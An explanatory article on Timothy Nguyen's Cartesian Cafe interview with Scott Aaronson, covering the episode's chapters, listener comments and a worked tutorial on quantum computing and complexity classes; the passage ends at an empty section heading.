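# Timothy Nguyen's Cartesian Cafe interview with Scott Aaronson on quantum computing, complexity and AI

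## What is the interview, and how did listeners respond?

"Quantum Computing: Dismantling the Hype" is a video conversation between the mathematician Timothy Nguyen and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, lasting three hours and five minutes. Nguyen published it on 22 November 2022 as an episode of his podcast, The Cartesian Cafe. Aaronson spends most of it teaching the basic theory of quantum computing, including what quantum computers probably cannot do. Artificial intelligence comes up briefly in the personal introduction, because Aaronson was then on leave from his university to work on AI safety at OpenAI, the company behind the GPT language models.

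Aaronson is a professor at the University of Texas at Austin, where he directs the Quantum Information Center. He taught at MIT from 2007 to 2016 and won the ACM Prize in Computing in 2020. Many people outside the field know him through his blog, Shtetl-Optimized, where he has spent nearly two decades correcting inflated claims about quantum computers. Five months after the episode, the podcast host Filan (2023) introduced him as a visiting scientist spending a year at OpenAI to work on the theoretical foundations of AI safety. By January 2024, Aaronson was describing the stay to The Texas Orator (2024) as "a couple of years".

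Nguyen worked on gauge theory, the geometry behind particle physics, before moving to AI. His HowTheLightGetsIn festival biography, *Timothy Nguyen*, places him at Google DeepMind. Nguyen describes *The Cartesian Cafe* as a podcast where he and his guest write down formulas, draw pictures and reason about them together on a whiteboard. A month before Aaronson's visit, he spent over two hours with the mathematics YouTuber Grant Sanderson on why no general formula solves fifth-degree equations. The Aaronson episode works at a similar level. In *Dismantling Quantum Hype with Tim Nguyen*, the blog post announcing the episode, Aaronson described it as an extremely compressed version of his undergraduate course, much more technical than an ordinary podcast but much less technical than the course.

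### The ideas behind the conversation

Aaronson studies computational complexity, or how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the input. Schoolbook multiplication of two 100-digit numbers takes about 10,000 single-digit multiplications, and doubling the number of digits only quadruples the work. Searching through every setting of 100 on-off switches takes up to 2^100 trials, roughly a 1 followed by thirty zeros, and each additional switch doubles the total. Complexity theorists call the first kind of growth polynomial and the second exponential. As a rule of thumb, they regard polynomial methods as practical and exponential ones as hopeless on large inputs. One fast method is enough to prove that a problem is easy, but proving that a problem is hard requires ruling out every possible fast method, including those nobody has thought of.

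A quantum computer computes with qubits. An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, while a qubit has an amplitude for each. An amplitude is a number, possibly negative or complex, whose squared size gives the probability of a measurement result. With amplitudes of 3/5 for 0 and −4/5 for 1, a measurement gives 0 with probability 36% and 1 with probability 64%. A register of n qubits has an amplitude for each of the 2^n possible strings of bits, so 300 qubits have more amplitudes than the observable universe has atoms. But a measurement returns only one string, so the computer cannot try every answer at once and output the right one. Any advantage has to come from interference, in which amplitudes that lead to the same result add or cancel.

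A language model is an AI system that has learned from a very large collection of writing to predict the next piece of a text, usually a word or part of one. It produces text by repeatedly picking a likely next piece and adding it to what is there. Even a model that predicts well may produce text that is false or not what the user wanted. For example, a likely continuation of a medical question may be a common mistake. AI alignment, the background to Aaronson's work at OpenAI, is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. When the episode came out, eight days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, few people outside the technology world had used a language model.

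### How the three hours divide

The episode's own page, The Cartesian Cafe's *Scott Aaronson* (2022), carries a list of timed chapters in seven parts.

| Part | Starts at | Length | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0:00 | 23 min | Aaronson's life, blog and work |
| II | 22:57 | 13 min | Overview and common misconceptions |
| III | 36:10 | 21 min | Bits, qubits, entanglement, measurement |
| IV | 57:02 | 39 min | Quantum gates and circuits |
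| V | 1:35:48 | 33 min | The black-box model and a first quantum speedup |
| VI | 2:08:41 | 35 min | Complexity classes |
| VII | 2:43:46 | 21 min | Quantum supremacy experiments |

The technical lesson takes up 162 of the 185 minutes. The three long parts in the middle, on circuits, speedup and complexity classes, fill over half the episode, and news about quantum hardware doesn't come until 2:43:46. The page also corrects a sign in a matrix on the whiteboard at 59:03, which gives a fair idea of how technical the lesson is.

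AI comes up in the first part. After nine minutes on blogging, a marker at 09:56 includes the words "AI safety, machine learning" and mentions the sabbatical at OpenAI. The next marker, 58 seconds later, is a joke about Aaronson's field: "I study what we can't do with computers we don't have". The joke describes quantum complexity theory, so the conversation had probably returned to his research by then. But the list has no more markers for the next twelve minutes, until the technical part begins, so it does not show how much of that time concerns AI.

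### The companion video

Nguyen and Aaronson also recorded a shorter addendum about two ambitious theories of physics developed outside universities. Each man had criticised one of the theories in writing.

In February 2021 Nguyen and a co-author, Theo Polya, published a critique of Geometric Unity, a proposed theory of everything by Eric Weinstein, an investor and podcaster with a Harvard doctorate in mathematics. Weinstein starts from the geometry of general relativity and places our four-dimensional spacetime inside a space of 14 dimensions, four for position and ten for the numbers that fix distances and angles at each point. Equations in the larger space would then account for all the known forces and particles. Nguyen and Polya worked from a recorded lecture because Weinstein had not yet released a paper. They objected mainly to the "Shiab" operator, a mathematical rule that Weinstein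 invented and that his equations depend on. Nguyen told the reporter for Vice's *Eric Weinstein Says He Solved the Universe's Mysteries. Scientists Disagree* that Weinstein had never properly defined the operator, and that the theory therefore made no mathematical sense, let alone physical sense.

Weinstein released a paper that spring, in which he conceded that he could no longer find the notes that had originally picked out the operator. Nguyen pointed this out in notes for the podcasters Kavanagh and Browne (2021), in *Interview with Tim Nguyen on Geometric Unity*. Weinstein disputed other objections. For example, he said his critics had wrongly assumed that the theory used supersymmetry, a proposed pairing of the two basic families of particles. Nguyen answered that Weinstein himself had mentioned supersymmetry in an interview. The missing operator is the more serious problem, because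 the theory has no definite equations without it.

Aaronson was criticising *A New Kind of Science*, which the software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram self-published in 2002. Its theme is that very simple programs can produce very complex behaviour, and Wolfram suggested that the universe might be such a program. Aaronson (2002), in *Book Review on A New Kind of Science*, granted that the book was impressive as popularisation, but found much of its content familiar and some of it wrong. Wolfram had proposed to prove that a problem is hard by examining every very small computing machine and showing that none solves it quickly. Aaronson objected that the number of machines increases very rapidly with their size, and that no general procedure can even determine whether a given machine ever stops.

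His argument about physics uses a game for two separated players, Alice and Bob. Each receives a random bit and, without communicating, must answer with a bit. They win if their answers match, unless both received a 1, in which case their answers must differ. With only strategies and random numbers arranged in advance, they win at most 75% of the time. If they share a pair of entangled qubits, which give correlated results at any distance, a procedure in the review lets them win about 80% of the time. Winning more than 75% of the time violates Bell's inequality and rules out theories in which each particle carries its answers with it.

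Wolfram knew this and added "long-range threads", hidden connections between particles that had once met. He also wanted to keep special relativity, under which observers in relative motion can disagree about whether Alice or Bob measured first, so his rules were supposed to give the same outcome in either order. Aaronson showed that such rules can't beat the 75% limit, even with the threads. Whoever measures first can't have been affected by anything on the other player's side. If the order makes no difference to the outcome, this is true of both players in the same round, so they are back to a prearranged strategy. Todd Rowland, an employee of Wolfram, replied that a single event might straddle the thread and contain both measurements. Aaronson answered that such an event would be simultaneous for some observers and not for others, and that relativity forbids singling out a privileged group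 of observers in this way.

Wolfram kept working on the project. He later told Scientific American (*Physicists Criticize Stephen Wolfram's 'Theory of Everything'*) that he blamed himself for not having changed physics twenty years earlier, but also faulted some physicists for standing in the way.

### The response

Most of the evidence for how listeners responded comes from the 74 comments under Aaronson's post, a small sample of people who already read his blog and chose to write. Aaronson wrote twelve of the comments himself, and only five clearly refer to the writer having watched or heard either recording. About fourteen are part of an argument over sexual harassment and dating that had nothing to do with the video and that several readers blamed on a single troll. Comment 60, in which a reader apologises for having thought Aaronson's year at OpenAI a waste, mentions a transcript, but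 it seems to respond to a separate lecture on AI safety rather than to the episode.

The commenters who discussed the main video liked it. Aaronson had joked in his post that the level might suit "some nonempty subset of readers", and a commenter called Triceratops assured him that there is an audience for material between popular science and graduate school, though such material gets less attention online than short, flashy videos. Triceratops also singled out the explanation that superposition, in which a qubit has amplitudes for both 0 and 1, is neither "and" nor "or" but a third thing. Another commenter, fred, found Aaronson's writing too compressed for the general public and his speech much easier to follow. Only shaoyu asked for more, praising the video but wishing that it had covered Bell's inequality and the current state of experiments.

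Only Mitchell Porter defended Geometric Unity. He did not claim that the theory was correct, but thought it more interesting than its critics realised. He said the best-known objection is that the Shiab operator forces the theory's symmetry group to use complex numbers, which has bad physical consequences. Porter argued that Weinstein wants to accept those consequences and that similar constructions are known to work in lower dimensions, so someone should build a small-scale version of the theory to see whether it works. This is a reasonable research suggestion, but by making it Porter concedes Nguyen's point, since nobody yet knows whether the construction can work in 14 dimensions.

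The longest argument, about twenty comments, began with a reader who had watched the companion video and could not accept that the universe generates randomness. The reader asked how anyone could prove that an event has no hidden cause, and why physicists would stop looking for one. Aaronson replied that quantum mechanics has correctly predicted every experiment on small numbers of qubits. He said a deterministic theory that makes the same predictions needs hidden influences that act across any distance, which goes against the spirit of relativity, and explains nothing more. He saw no reason why a law of nature could not include exact probabilities. He added that a reader who still objected could adopt the many-worlds view, in which every outcome occurs and the only randomness is in which one an observer experiences.

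Others then brought up superdeterminism, which rejects an assumption behind Bell's result. The 75% limit holds only if the questions put to Alice and Bob are independent of the hidden state of their particles. If everything has been correlated since the beginning of the universe, the particles can be prepared for the exact questions that will be asked. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder defends a version of this idea, and Adam Treat cited a paper of hers with Tim Palmer as evidence that it needs no grand conspiracy in the universe's starting conditions. Aaronson thought the conspiracy was still there under "a gigantic pile of fancy language", and called the programme a scientific dead end. He added that experts opposed it by a hundred or a thousand to one.

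The head count is the weakest part of his case. He allowed that he might eventually have to study the paper and write about it in detail, and when Treat pointed to a newer model whose authors say it needs no more fine-tuning than ordinary quantum mechanics, he did not reply. A better objection came from a commenter signing as WA, who argued that science has to assume that experiments can reveal the laws of nature. Aaronson endorsed it warmly. A drug trial is informative because the coin toss that assigns patients to the drug or the placebo is independent of how ill they are. Anyone who rejects this kind of independence for particles has to explain why it holds everywhere else.

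Nguyen devoted a separate episode to Bell's inequality a year later, in December 2023, talking with the philosopher Tim Maudlin for two hours and 42 minutes. One chapter covered the independence assumption that Aaronson's readers had been arguing about.

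## How can a quantum computer beat an ordinary one?

Measuring qubits returns only one string. If someone gives 100 qubits an equal amplitude for each of 2^100 candidate solutions and then measures them, they get one candidate at random. In Y Combinator's *Scott Aaronson on Computational Complexity Theory and Quantum Computers* (2018), Aaronson said they could have flipped a coin 100 times instead. Popular articles often say that a quantum computer works by trying every possible solution at once, which he called the most common misconception in his field. The Cartesian Cafe episode deals with such misconceptions at 24:13, before any of the mathematics.

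The replacement explanation, in the chapter at 33:09, is that every quantum algorithm arranges interference so that the contributions to each wrong answer cancel and those to the right answer add up. The hard part is doing this without knowing which answer is right. The next hour and a half of the episode builds up to one complete example. Aaronson's undergraduate lecture notes, *Introduction to Quantum Information Science* (2018), work through the same material more slowly.

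### Joint states and measurement

The lesson starts at 36:10 with ordinary bits. Someone unsure of the values of two bits can describe them with four probabilities, one each for 00, 01, 10 and 11. Suppose the first bit is 0 with probability a and 1 with probability b, and the second is 0 with probability c and 1 with probability d. If the bits are independent, the four probabilities are ac, ad, bc and bd. Mathematicians call this way of combining two lists a tensor product.

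Two bits that are always equal, and equally likely to be 0 or 1, have probabilities 1/2, 0, 0 and 1/2. No choice of a, b, c and d gives ac, ad, bc and bd these values. The product abcd would have to be 1/4, because ac and bd are both 1/2, but also 0, because ad and bc are both 0. The bits are correlated, so we have to describe them together.

Qubits combine in the same way, with amplitudes in place of probabilities. By the same argument, a pair with amplitude 1/√2 for 00, 1/√2 for 11 and 0 for 01 and 10 can't be split into two separate qubits. Physicists call such a pair entangled. Measuring one qubit tells you what result the other will give, but this alone isn't mysterious (the interview has a chapter at 44:25 titled "What is not spooky action at a distance"). Aaronson compares it to two friends in Austin and San Francisco who get the same newspaper. Reading the headline in one city reveals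 the headline in the other, though nothing has travelled between them. A test like the game for Alice and Bob is needed to show that entanglement goes beyond this kind of correlation.

Measurement also differs from everything else that happens to a qubit. A quantum state left alone changes smoothly, predictably and reversibly, but a measurement suddenly gives a random result, and any information it doesn't capture is lost. Physicists still argue about how to reconcile the two. The Copenhagen interpretation, which the episode mentions at 52:41, accepts measurement as a basic rule. A programmer can do the same, since the rule gives the right probabilities whether or not it is basic.

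### What can 1,000 qubits store?

Describing 1,000 qubits takes 2,000 amplitudes, two for each qubit, if the qubits are not entangled. In general it takes 2^1000 amplitudes, a number with 302 digits. The chapter list includes a "philosophical aside" at 1:03:34 on how to "store" 2^1000 bits of information, and it rightly puts "store" in quotation marks.

Measuring the qubits gives 1,000 bits and destroys the superposition. Choosing a different measurement doesn't help, because it amounts to applying some gates first and then reading out 1,000 bits. Ordinary probability also produces enormous lists of numbers. A full description of 1,000 correlated coins takes 2^1000 probabilities, but the coins can't be used to store that much data.

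An ordinary computer can simulate a quantum one by storing the full list of amplitudes and updating it after every gate. So an ordinary computer with enough time and memory could solve anything a quantum computer can, but the simulation quickly becomes impractical as the number of qubits grows. In *Lecture 17, Thurs March 23*, an earlier version of the notes, Aaronson thinks it is a mistake to look for a single source of quantum power. He compares this to asking whether dropped keys fell because of the Earth's proximity, the curvature of spacetime or the person who let go. If either interference or entanglement were missing, an ordinary computer could simulate the machine easily.

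### Gates and circuits

A quantum gate changes the amplitudes of a few qubits, usually one or two. Each new amplitude is a weighted sum of the old ones. A matrix lists the weights, with one row for each new amplitude. The squared sizes of the new amplitudes must still add up to 1, because they are probabilities. Operations with these properties are called unitary, and each has an inverse that undoes it.

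The most useful gate in the episode is the Hadamard gate. The matrix labelled "Hadamard gate" on the whiteboard at 59:03 is a 45-degree rotation, according to The Cartesian Cafe's correction, and the real Hadamard gate appears at 1:11:00. The two matrices differ by a change of sign in the last column. In the table, a and b are the amplitudes for 0 and 1 before a gate is applied.

| | Hadamard gate | 45-degree rotation |
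|---|---|---|
| First row of the matrix | 1/√2, 1/√2 | 1/√2, −1/√2 |
| Second row of the matrix | 1/√2, −1/√2 | 1/√2, 1/√2 |
| New amplitude for 0 | (a + b)/√2 | (a − b)/√2 |
| New amplitude for 1 | (a − b)/√2 | (a + b)/√2 |

A 45-degree rotation and a Hadamard gate both turn a definite 0 into amplitudes of 1/√2 for 0 and for 1, so the slip is easy to miss until the operation is repeated. Two rotations add up to 90 degrees and turn the 0 into a definite 1, whereas two Hadamard gates bring back the 0.

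The second case is the simplest example of interference. After one Hadamard gate, a measurement would give 0 or 1 with equal probability. The second gate creates two paths to each result. The paths to 0 have amplitudes of 1/2 and 1/2, which add up to 1, while the paths to 1 have amplitudes of 1/2 and −1/2, which cancel. The result is therefore certain to be 0, whereas tossing a coin a second time would leave it as random as before.

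A second gate, the controlled NOT or CNOT, flips one qubit if another is 1. Starting from 00, a Hadamard gate on the first qubit followed by a CNOT on the second produces the entangled pair described above. Such a sequence of gates is called a circuit. Its diagram has a horizontal line for each qubit and symbols for the gates, with time running from left to right.

A small set of gates can approximate any unitary operation as closely as desired, but not every set works. The Hadamard gate, the CNOT gate and a gate that multiplies the amplitude for 1 by the imaginary number i can together create superposition, entanglement and complex amplitudes. But an ordinary computer can efficiently simulate any circuit that uses only these gates if the qubits all start at 0. According to Aaronson, replacing the Hadamard gate with almost any other gate removes this limitation.

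Several chapters in this part of the episode cover what lies between a circuit diagram and a working computer. One, at 1:14:55, is about preparing quantum states. A computation normally starts with every qubit at 0, and gates have to produce any other starting state. Each gate has only a few adjustable numbers, while a general state of n qubits has 2^n amplitudes, so most states take an exponential number of gates to prepare. If an algorithm's step count leaves out preparing a complicated starting state, it may leave out most of the work.

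Another chapter, at 1:21:30, compares circuits with algorithms. A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, but an algorithm must handle inputs of every length. Theorists therefore use a family of circuits, one for each length, and require that an ordinary computer be able to write out each circuit's diagram quickly. Otherwise someone could build the answers to a very hard problem into the diagrams. Circuit families that meet this requirement are equivalent to the quantum Turing machine, an older model in which one machine handles inputs of all lengths.

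Nguyen and Aaronson discuss physical implementation at 1:28:45. Each gate acts on only a few qubits because particles interact only a few at a time, so engineers have to build larger operations out of these small ones. They also have to isolate the qubits. If information about a qubit's value leaks into the surroundings, interference disappears and the qubit behaves like an ordinary random bit. Physicists call this decoherence, and it is a main reason quantum computers are so hard to build.

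### Is a superposed query cheating?

It is usually very hard to prove that a problem needs a large circuit, whether ordinary or quantum. The black-box model, which the episode reaches at 1:35:48, makes proofs possible by counting only an algorithm's queries to a function f and ignoring all other computation. The algorithm has to discover some property of f, which takes n bits and returns 0 or 1. In each query, the algorithm submits an input and gets the output back, as a programmer might call a subroutine without reading its code, and it has no other way to learn about f.

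A quantum algorithm may submit a superposition of inputs to the box. Since quantum gates are reversible, the box keeps the input x and uses an extra answer qubit, which it flips when f(x) is 1. If the box replaced x with f(x) instead, a constant f would turn every input into the same output, and there would be no way to recover x.

The algorithm in the episode needs a slightly different box that multiplies the amplitude for x by −1 when f(x) is 1. The first box already does this if the answer qubit starts with amplitude 1/√2 for 0 and −1/√2 for 1. Flipping the qubit swaps these two amplitudes, which is the same as multiplying both by −1. That minus sign can be applied to the amplitude for x instead, leaving the answer qubit in its starting state.

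The chapter list at 1:39:03 includes the objection "how is quantum querying not cheating?" The worry is reasonable, because an ordinary algorithm gets one value of f per query, while the quantum algorithm submits all 2^n inputs together. The rules may seem to build in the advantage that the model is supposed to measure.

Anyone with an efficient ordinary program for f can build the quantum box. For inputs of a fixed length, the program is equivalent to a circuit of NAND gates, each of which outputs 0 only if both its inputs are 1. A NAND gate loses information, but the Toffoli gate can compute NAND reversibly. It acts on three bits and flips the third if the first two are both 1, so if the third starts at 1, it ends up as the NAND of the other two. Replacing every NAND gate this way gives a reversible circuit of about the same size. The Toffoli gate is also a valid quantum gate, and because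 quantum gates are linear, a circuit that works on each input also works on any superposition of inputs. One quantum query therefore takes about as much computation as running the program, which an ordinary computer can also do.

However, the Toffoli gates leave intermediate results, called garbage, in the extra bits. An ordinary computer can ignore or erase its garbage, but a quantum computer can't. For example, a Hadamard gate turns a qubit with amplitudes 1/√2 and 1/√2 into a definite 0. But if a garbage qubit holds a copy of that qubit's value, the pair is entangled, with amplitude 1/√2 for 00 and for 11. After a Hadamard gate on the first qubit, the four amplitudes are 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and −1/2, and the first qubit gives 0 only half the time. The computer's own garbage has caused decoherence, because the two contributions that should have cancelled now belong to results with different garbage.

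Charles Bennett found the remedy in the 1970s, while studying reversible versions of ordinary computation. The computer runs the circuit forwards to get f(x) and the garbage, then copies f(x) into a clean qubit with a CNOT. It then runs the whole circuit backwards, which returns the garbage to zeros and leaves only x and the copied answer. This "uncomputing" roughly doubles the number of steps. The procedure has to keep x, because a circuit that turned x into f(x) alone could be run backwards to find x, and cryptographers rely on functions for which that should be infeasible.

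So counting superposed queries is fair, with two caveats. If f is a table of 2^n values that no shorter program can compute, the circuit is roughly as large as the table, and each query takes an enormous amount of computation. If there is a short program, an ordinary computer might get more information by examining the code than by calling it, and a proof that an ordinary computer needs many queries doesn't rule this out. A speedup in the black-box model is therefore good evidence for a speedup on a real problem, but not a proof.

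### One query with the Deutsch-Jozsa algorithm

The worked example, at 1:57:54, is an algorithm by David Deutsch and Richard Jozsa. It determines whether a function f is constant, with the same output for every input, or balanced, with output 0 for exactly half the inputs and 1 for the other half. The function is guaranteed to be one or the other.

The algorithm starts with every qubit at 0, applies a Hadamard gate to each, makes one sign-changing query, applies a Hadamard gate to each qubit again, and measures them. For two bits, an example of a constant function is f(x) = 0, and an example of a balanced function is f(x) = x1 XOR x2, which is 1 when the bits differ.

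| Stage | Function | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | either | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First Hadamard gates | either | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Query | constant 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Query | XOR | 1/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| Second Hadamard gates | constant 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second Hadamard gates | XOR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the last step, the second pair of Hadamard gates sends half of each amplitude to 00, with no change of sign. If f is always 0, the four contributions are 1/4 each and add up to 1. For XOR, they are 1/4, −1/4, −1/4 and 1/4, which add up to 0. If f is always 1, every sign is reversed and the amplitude for 00 is −1, so the probability of measuring 00 is still 1. A measurement of 00 therefore means that f is constant, and any other result means that it is balanced. The algorithm does not determine f(x) for any particular x.

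The method depends on the details from earlier in the lesson. If the box left a copy of x behind as garbage, the four contributions would belong to four different results, and 00 would turn up a quarter of the time for both functions. If the mistaken matrix from 59:03 replaced the Hadamard gates, the amplitude for 00 would be 0 for the constant function and 1 for XOR, so the same rule would give the wrong answer for both.

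The quantum algorithm needs only one query for any number of bits. For n bits, an ordinary algorithm that allows no chance of error may need 2^(n−1) + 1 queries, because the first half of the inputs it tries could all give the same output even if f is balanced. That is three queries for two bits and about 6 × 10^29 for 100 bits.

The comparison is less impressive if the ordinary algorithm may choose inputs at random. When f is balanced, each new query has an even chance of disagreeing with the first. The chance of seeing no disagreement is 1 in 32 after six queries and about one in a million after 21, however large n is. Aaronson tells students that five or six queries are typically enough, and that the random method "would be perfectly fine in practice". The exponential gap exists only if the ordinary computer must never make a mistake, and that requirement is strange because real quantum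 computers make mistakes too. Quantum algorithms did not show a large advantage over random methods until Daniel Simon and Peter Shor found theirs in 1994.

The Deutsch-Jozsa algorithm also depends on the guarantee that f is constant or balanced. Suppose instead that f is 1 for one input, the only solution to some problem, and 0 for all the others. The query includes the correct input, but the final amplitude for all zeros is 1 − 2/2^n. With 100 bits, the measurement will almost certainly give all zeros, which is also the result when there is no solution.

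## What can quantum computers not do, and has an advantage been shown?

The Deutsch-Jozsa algorithm fails to find a single hidden solution among 2^100 candidates, but a better quantum algorithm might succeed. The sixth part of the episode covers which problems quantum computers can probably solve quickly and which they probably can't, and the last part covers whether any quantum computer has already beaten ordinary computers.

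### From Simon's algorithm to Shor's

In Daniel Simon's 1994 problem, a function f takes n bits and hides a secret n-bit string s that is not all zeros. Two different inputs give the same output exactly when they differ in every position where s has a 1 and nowhere else. The task is to find s. An ordinary algorithm, even a randomized one, can do little except query f until two outputs match. This takes about 2^(n/2) queries, or roughly 10^15 for 100 bits.

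The quantum algorithm queries a superposition of all inputs and measures the output, which leaves an equal superposition of the two inputs that give that output. Measuring these immediately would return one of the two at random, which is useless because the next run would almost certainly produce a different pair. So the algorithm applies a Hadamard gate to each qubit before measuring. The contributions from the two inputs then cancel for every string that has an odd number of 1s in common with s. If s is 110, only 000, 001, 110 and 111 can appear. A result of 001 shows that the third bit of s is 0, and a result of 110 shows that the first two bits are equal, so s must be 110. For 100 bits, slightly more than 100 runs are usually enough. Chatwin-Davies (2020), in *Introductory Notes on Quantum Information and Computation*, uses Simon's problem to prove that quantum computers beat ordinary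 ones that make random choices, at least in the black-box model.

Peter Shor realised that a similar method could find how many steps a sequence takes to repeat, and that this is enough to factor large numbers. To factor 15, one can divide successive powers of 7 by 15 and keep the remainders, which are 7, 4, 13, 1, 7, 4 and so on, repeating every four steps. Half of four is two, so the next step is to compute 7^2, which is 49. Its neighbours are 48, which shares the factor 3 with 15, and 50, which shares the factor 5. If the repeat length is odd or the neighbours give no useful factor, one starts again with another number in place of 7.

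For a number with hundreds of digits, the repeat length is usually far too large to find by listing remainders. Shor's algorithm computes the remainders for a superposition of exponents, then applies the quantum Fourier transform, which serves the same purpose as the Hadamard gates in Simon's algorithm. Amplitudes add up at results that reveal the repeat length and mostly cancel elsewhere.

Unlike Simon's function, which is a black box, Shor's can be written as a short program. Shor's algorithm therefore solves a real problem, factoring, and the widely used RSA encryption system relies on that problem being hard. But nobody has proved that factoring is hard for ordinary computers. Aaronson (2026), in *Every call*, mentioned rumours that AI companies had broken current encryption, but had no "specific, actionable information" about them. If someone published a fast way to factor on ordinary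 computers, Shor's algorithm would still work, but it would no longer be evidence of a large quantum advantage.

### P, NP and BQP

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which an ordinary computer can check a proof of a yes answer in polynomial time. BQP is the class that a quantum computer can solve in polynomial time with at most a one-third chance of error on any input. The exact figure of one third hardly matters, because a majority vote over a few hundred runs makes an error extremely unlikely. The episode also covers EQP (at 2:18:18), which allows no errors. The Deutsch-Jozsa algorithm meets this requirement, but only if its gates are perfect.

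Factoring becomes a yes-or-no problem if we ask whether a number has a factor between 2 and some limit. Such a factor proves a yes answer, and the full list of prime factors proves a no answer, since a computer can quickly check that each is prime and that they multiply to the original number. This question and its opposite, whether there is no such factor, are therefore both in NP. The computer scientist Ben Recht calls problems like this "tricky edge-case problems" in *Cryptopocalypse* (2026).

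An NP-complete problem is a problem in NP that every other problem in NP can be quickly translated into. The standard example is satisfiability, which asks whether some setting of on-off variables makes a logical formula true. A fast algorithm for satisfiability would give fast algorithms for everything in NP, including many scheduling and packing problems. If factoring were NP-complete, every formula with no solution would have a short proof of that fact, which most theorists doubt. So Shor's algorithm for factoring is not evidence that quantum computers can solve NP-complete problems quickly.

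The table also includes PSPACE, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time.

| Relationship | Status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| NP contains P | Proved | The checker can ignore the proof and solve the problem |
| BQP contains P | Proved | Toffoli gates can carry out any ordinary computation |
| PSPACE contains BQP | Proved | An ordinary computer can add up the contributions to a result one at a time |
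| NP is larger than P | Believed | Decades of work have produced no fast algorithm for satisfiability |
| BQP is larger than P | Believed | Factoring has no known fast ordinary algorithm |
| BQP does not contain NP | Believed | Quantum search has a square-root limit |
| NP does not contain BQP | Believed | Some quantum results seem to have no short ordinary proof |

PSPACE contains BQP, so a proof that BQP is larger than P would also prove that PSPACE is larger than P, which would settle a hard question about ordinary computers.

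P versus NP was still open on 25 November 2026, but AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had proved VP ≠ VNP, a version of P ≠ NP for calculations made of additions and multiplications. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that he now felt a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far".

### The limit on quantum search

In 1996 Lov Grover discovered a quantum algorithm for finding one solution among N candidates. It starts by giving each candidate an amplitude of 1/√N. Each round makes one query, which reverses the sign of the solution's amplitude, and then reflects all the amplitudes about their average. This raises the solution's amplitude by about 2/√N, so it gets close to 1 after roughly 0.8 × √N rounds.

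For 2^100 candidates, that is about 9 × 10^14 queries. At a billion queries a second, a quantum computer would finish the search in ten days, while an ordinary computer of the same speed would need about 20 trillion years on average. But this speedup is not enough for much larger problems. With 200 on-off switches instead of 100, Grover's algorithm would take about 30 trillion years.

No quantum algorithm can search much faster than Grover's in the black-box model. Charles Bennett, Ethan Bernstein, Gilles Brassard and Umesh Vazirani proved this before Grover found his algorithm. With no information about where the solution is, an algorithm has to divide its amplitude among N places, which leaves about 1/√N for a typical one. Each query can change the state by only about twice that amount, so it takes around √N queries to make a noticeable difference.

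This is the main reason experts doubt that quantum computers can solve NP-complete problems quickly, but it isn't a proof. A real satisfiability program can read the formula as well as test candidate solutions, which can make it much faster. In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that every ordinary algorithm for satisfiability takes exponential time. The new algorithm takes less than exponential time on formulas made of short clauses, so on large enough ones it would beat even Grover's search.

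Those formulas would have to be enormous. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm is just an exhaustive search for any formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* that the refutation also doesn't show that P equals NP. An algorithm's running time can grow more slowly than an exponential but still faster than any polynomial.

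It does weaken any argument that applies the black-box limit directly to real problems. The rest of the case against a fast quantum algorithm for NP-complete problems is that interference needs a pattern, like the repeating remainders in factoring, and nobody has found a suitable one in these problems. Claims that quantum computers will solve scheduling or packing problems exponentially faster usually overlook this. The chapter at 2:41:23, just after the comparison of NP and BQP, is called "Where quantum computing explanations go off the rails".

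### What did Google's computer do?

Factoring the numbers used in RSA would take a large quantum computer with error correction, which uses many physical qubits to protect each qubit of the computation. Experimenters therefore looked for an easier way to demonstrate quantum supremacy, which means doing any well-defined task, useful or not, that no ordinary computer can do in a feasible time. They chose sampling, where the device has to produce random results with the right probabilities.

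Aaronson and Alex Arkhipov proposed one such task, boson sampling, in 2011. Identical photons pass through a network of partly reflecting mirrors, and detectors record where they come out. The amplitude for each result is the permanent of a matrix, which is like a determinant with no minus signs in its formula. If one photon enters each side of a single half-reflecting mirror, the matrix is the Hadamard gate's, and the amplitude for one photon leaving on each side is −1/2 + 1/2 = 0, so the photons always leave together. Permanents of large matrices are extremely hard to compute. In *Quantum Computational Supremacy with Scott Aaronson*, Aaronson mentions an experiment with about 70 photons at the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC).

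However, the photons do not let anyone compute permanents. In ACM's *Quantum Computational Supremacy*, Aaronson rejected a proposed cryptographic use of boson sampling because reliably estimating a single probability would seem to need exponentially many samples.

Google's 2019 experiment used Sycamore, a chip with 53 working qubits. The team chose a random circuit with 20 layers of gates, ran it repeatedly, and recorded a string of 53 bits each time. A random circuit makes some of the 2^53 possible strings more likely than others, in a pattern that depends on the circuit. A good device should return the likelier strings more often.

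To score the output, the team calculated how likely an ideal device would be to return each recorded string. They averaged these probabilities, multiplied the result by 2^53 and subtracted 1. Random guessing scores about 0 and a perfect device scores about 1. Sycamore scored only about 0.002 on the largest circuits, but the team had collected millions of samples, enough to distinguish that score from zero. The score was also close to what they expected from the error rates of the individual gates.

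However, computing the score requires the same probabilities that are supposed to be infeasible for an ordinary computer to calculate. Google's team calculated scores for smaller and simplified circuits and extrapolated to the hardest ones. Nguyen and Aaronson discuss such difficulties at 2:52:03. The final chapter, at 3:04:22, is titled "Huge open question", but the question is not identified in the chapter list. One question that was certainly open in 2022 was whether a sampling experiment on existing hardware could be hard for an ordinary computer to imitate but easy for it to check.

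### How well has the claim held up?

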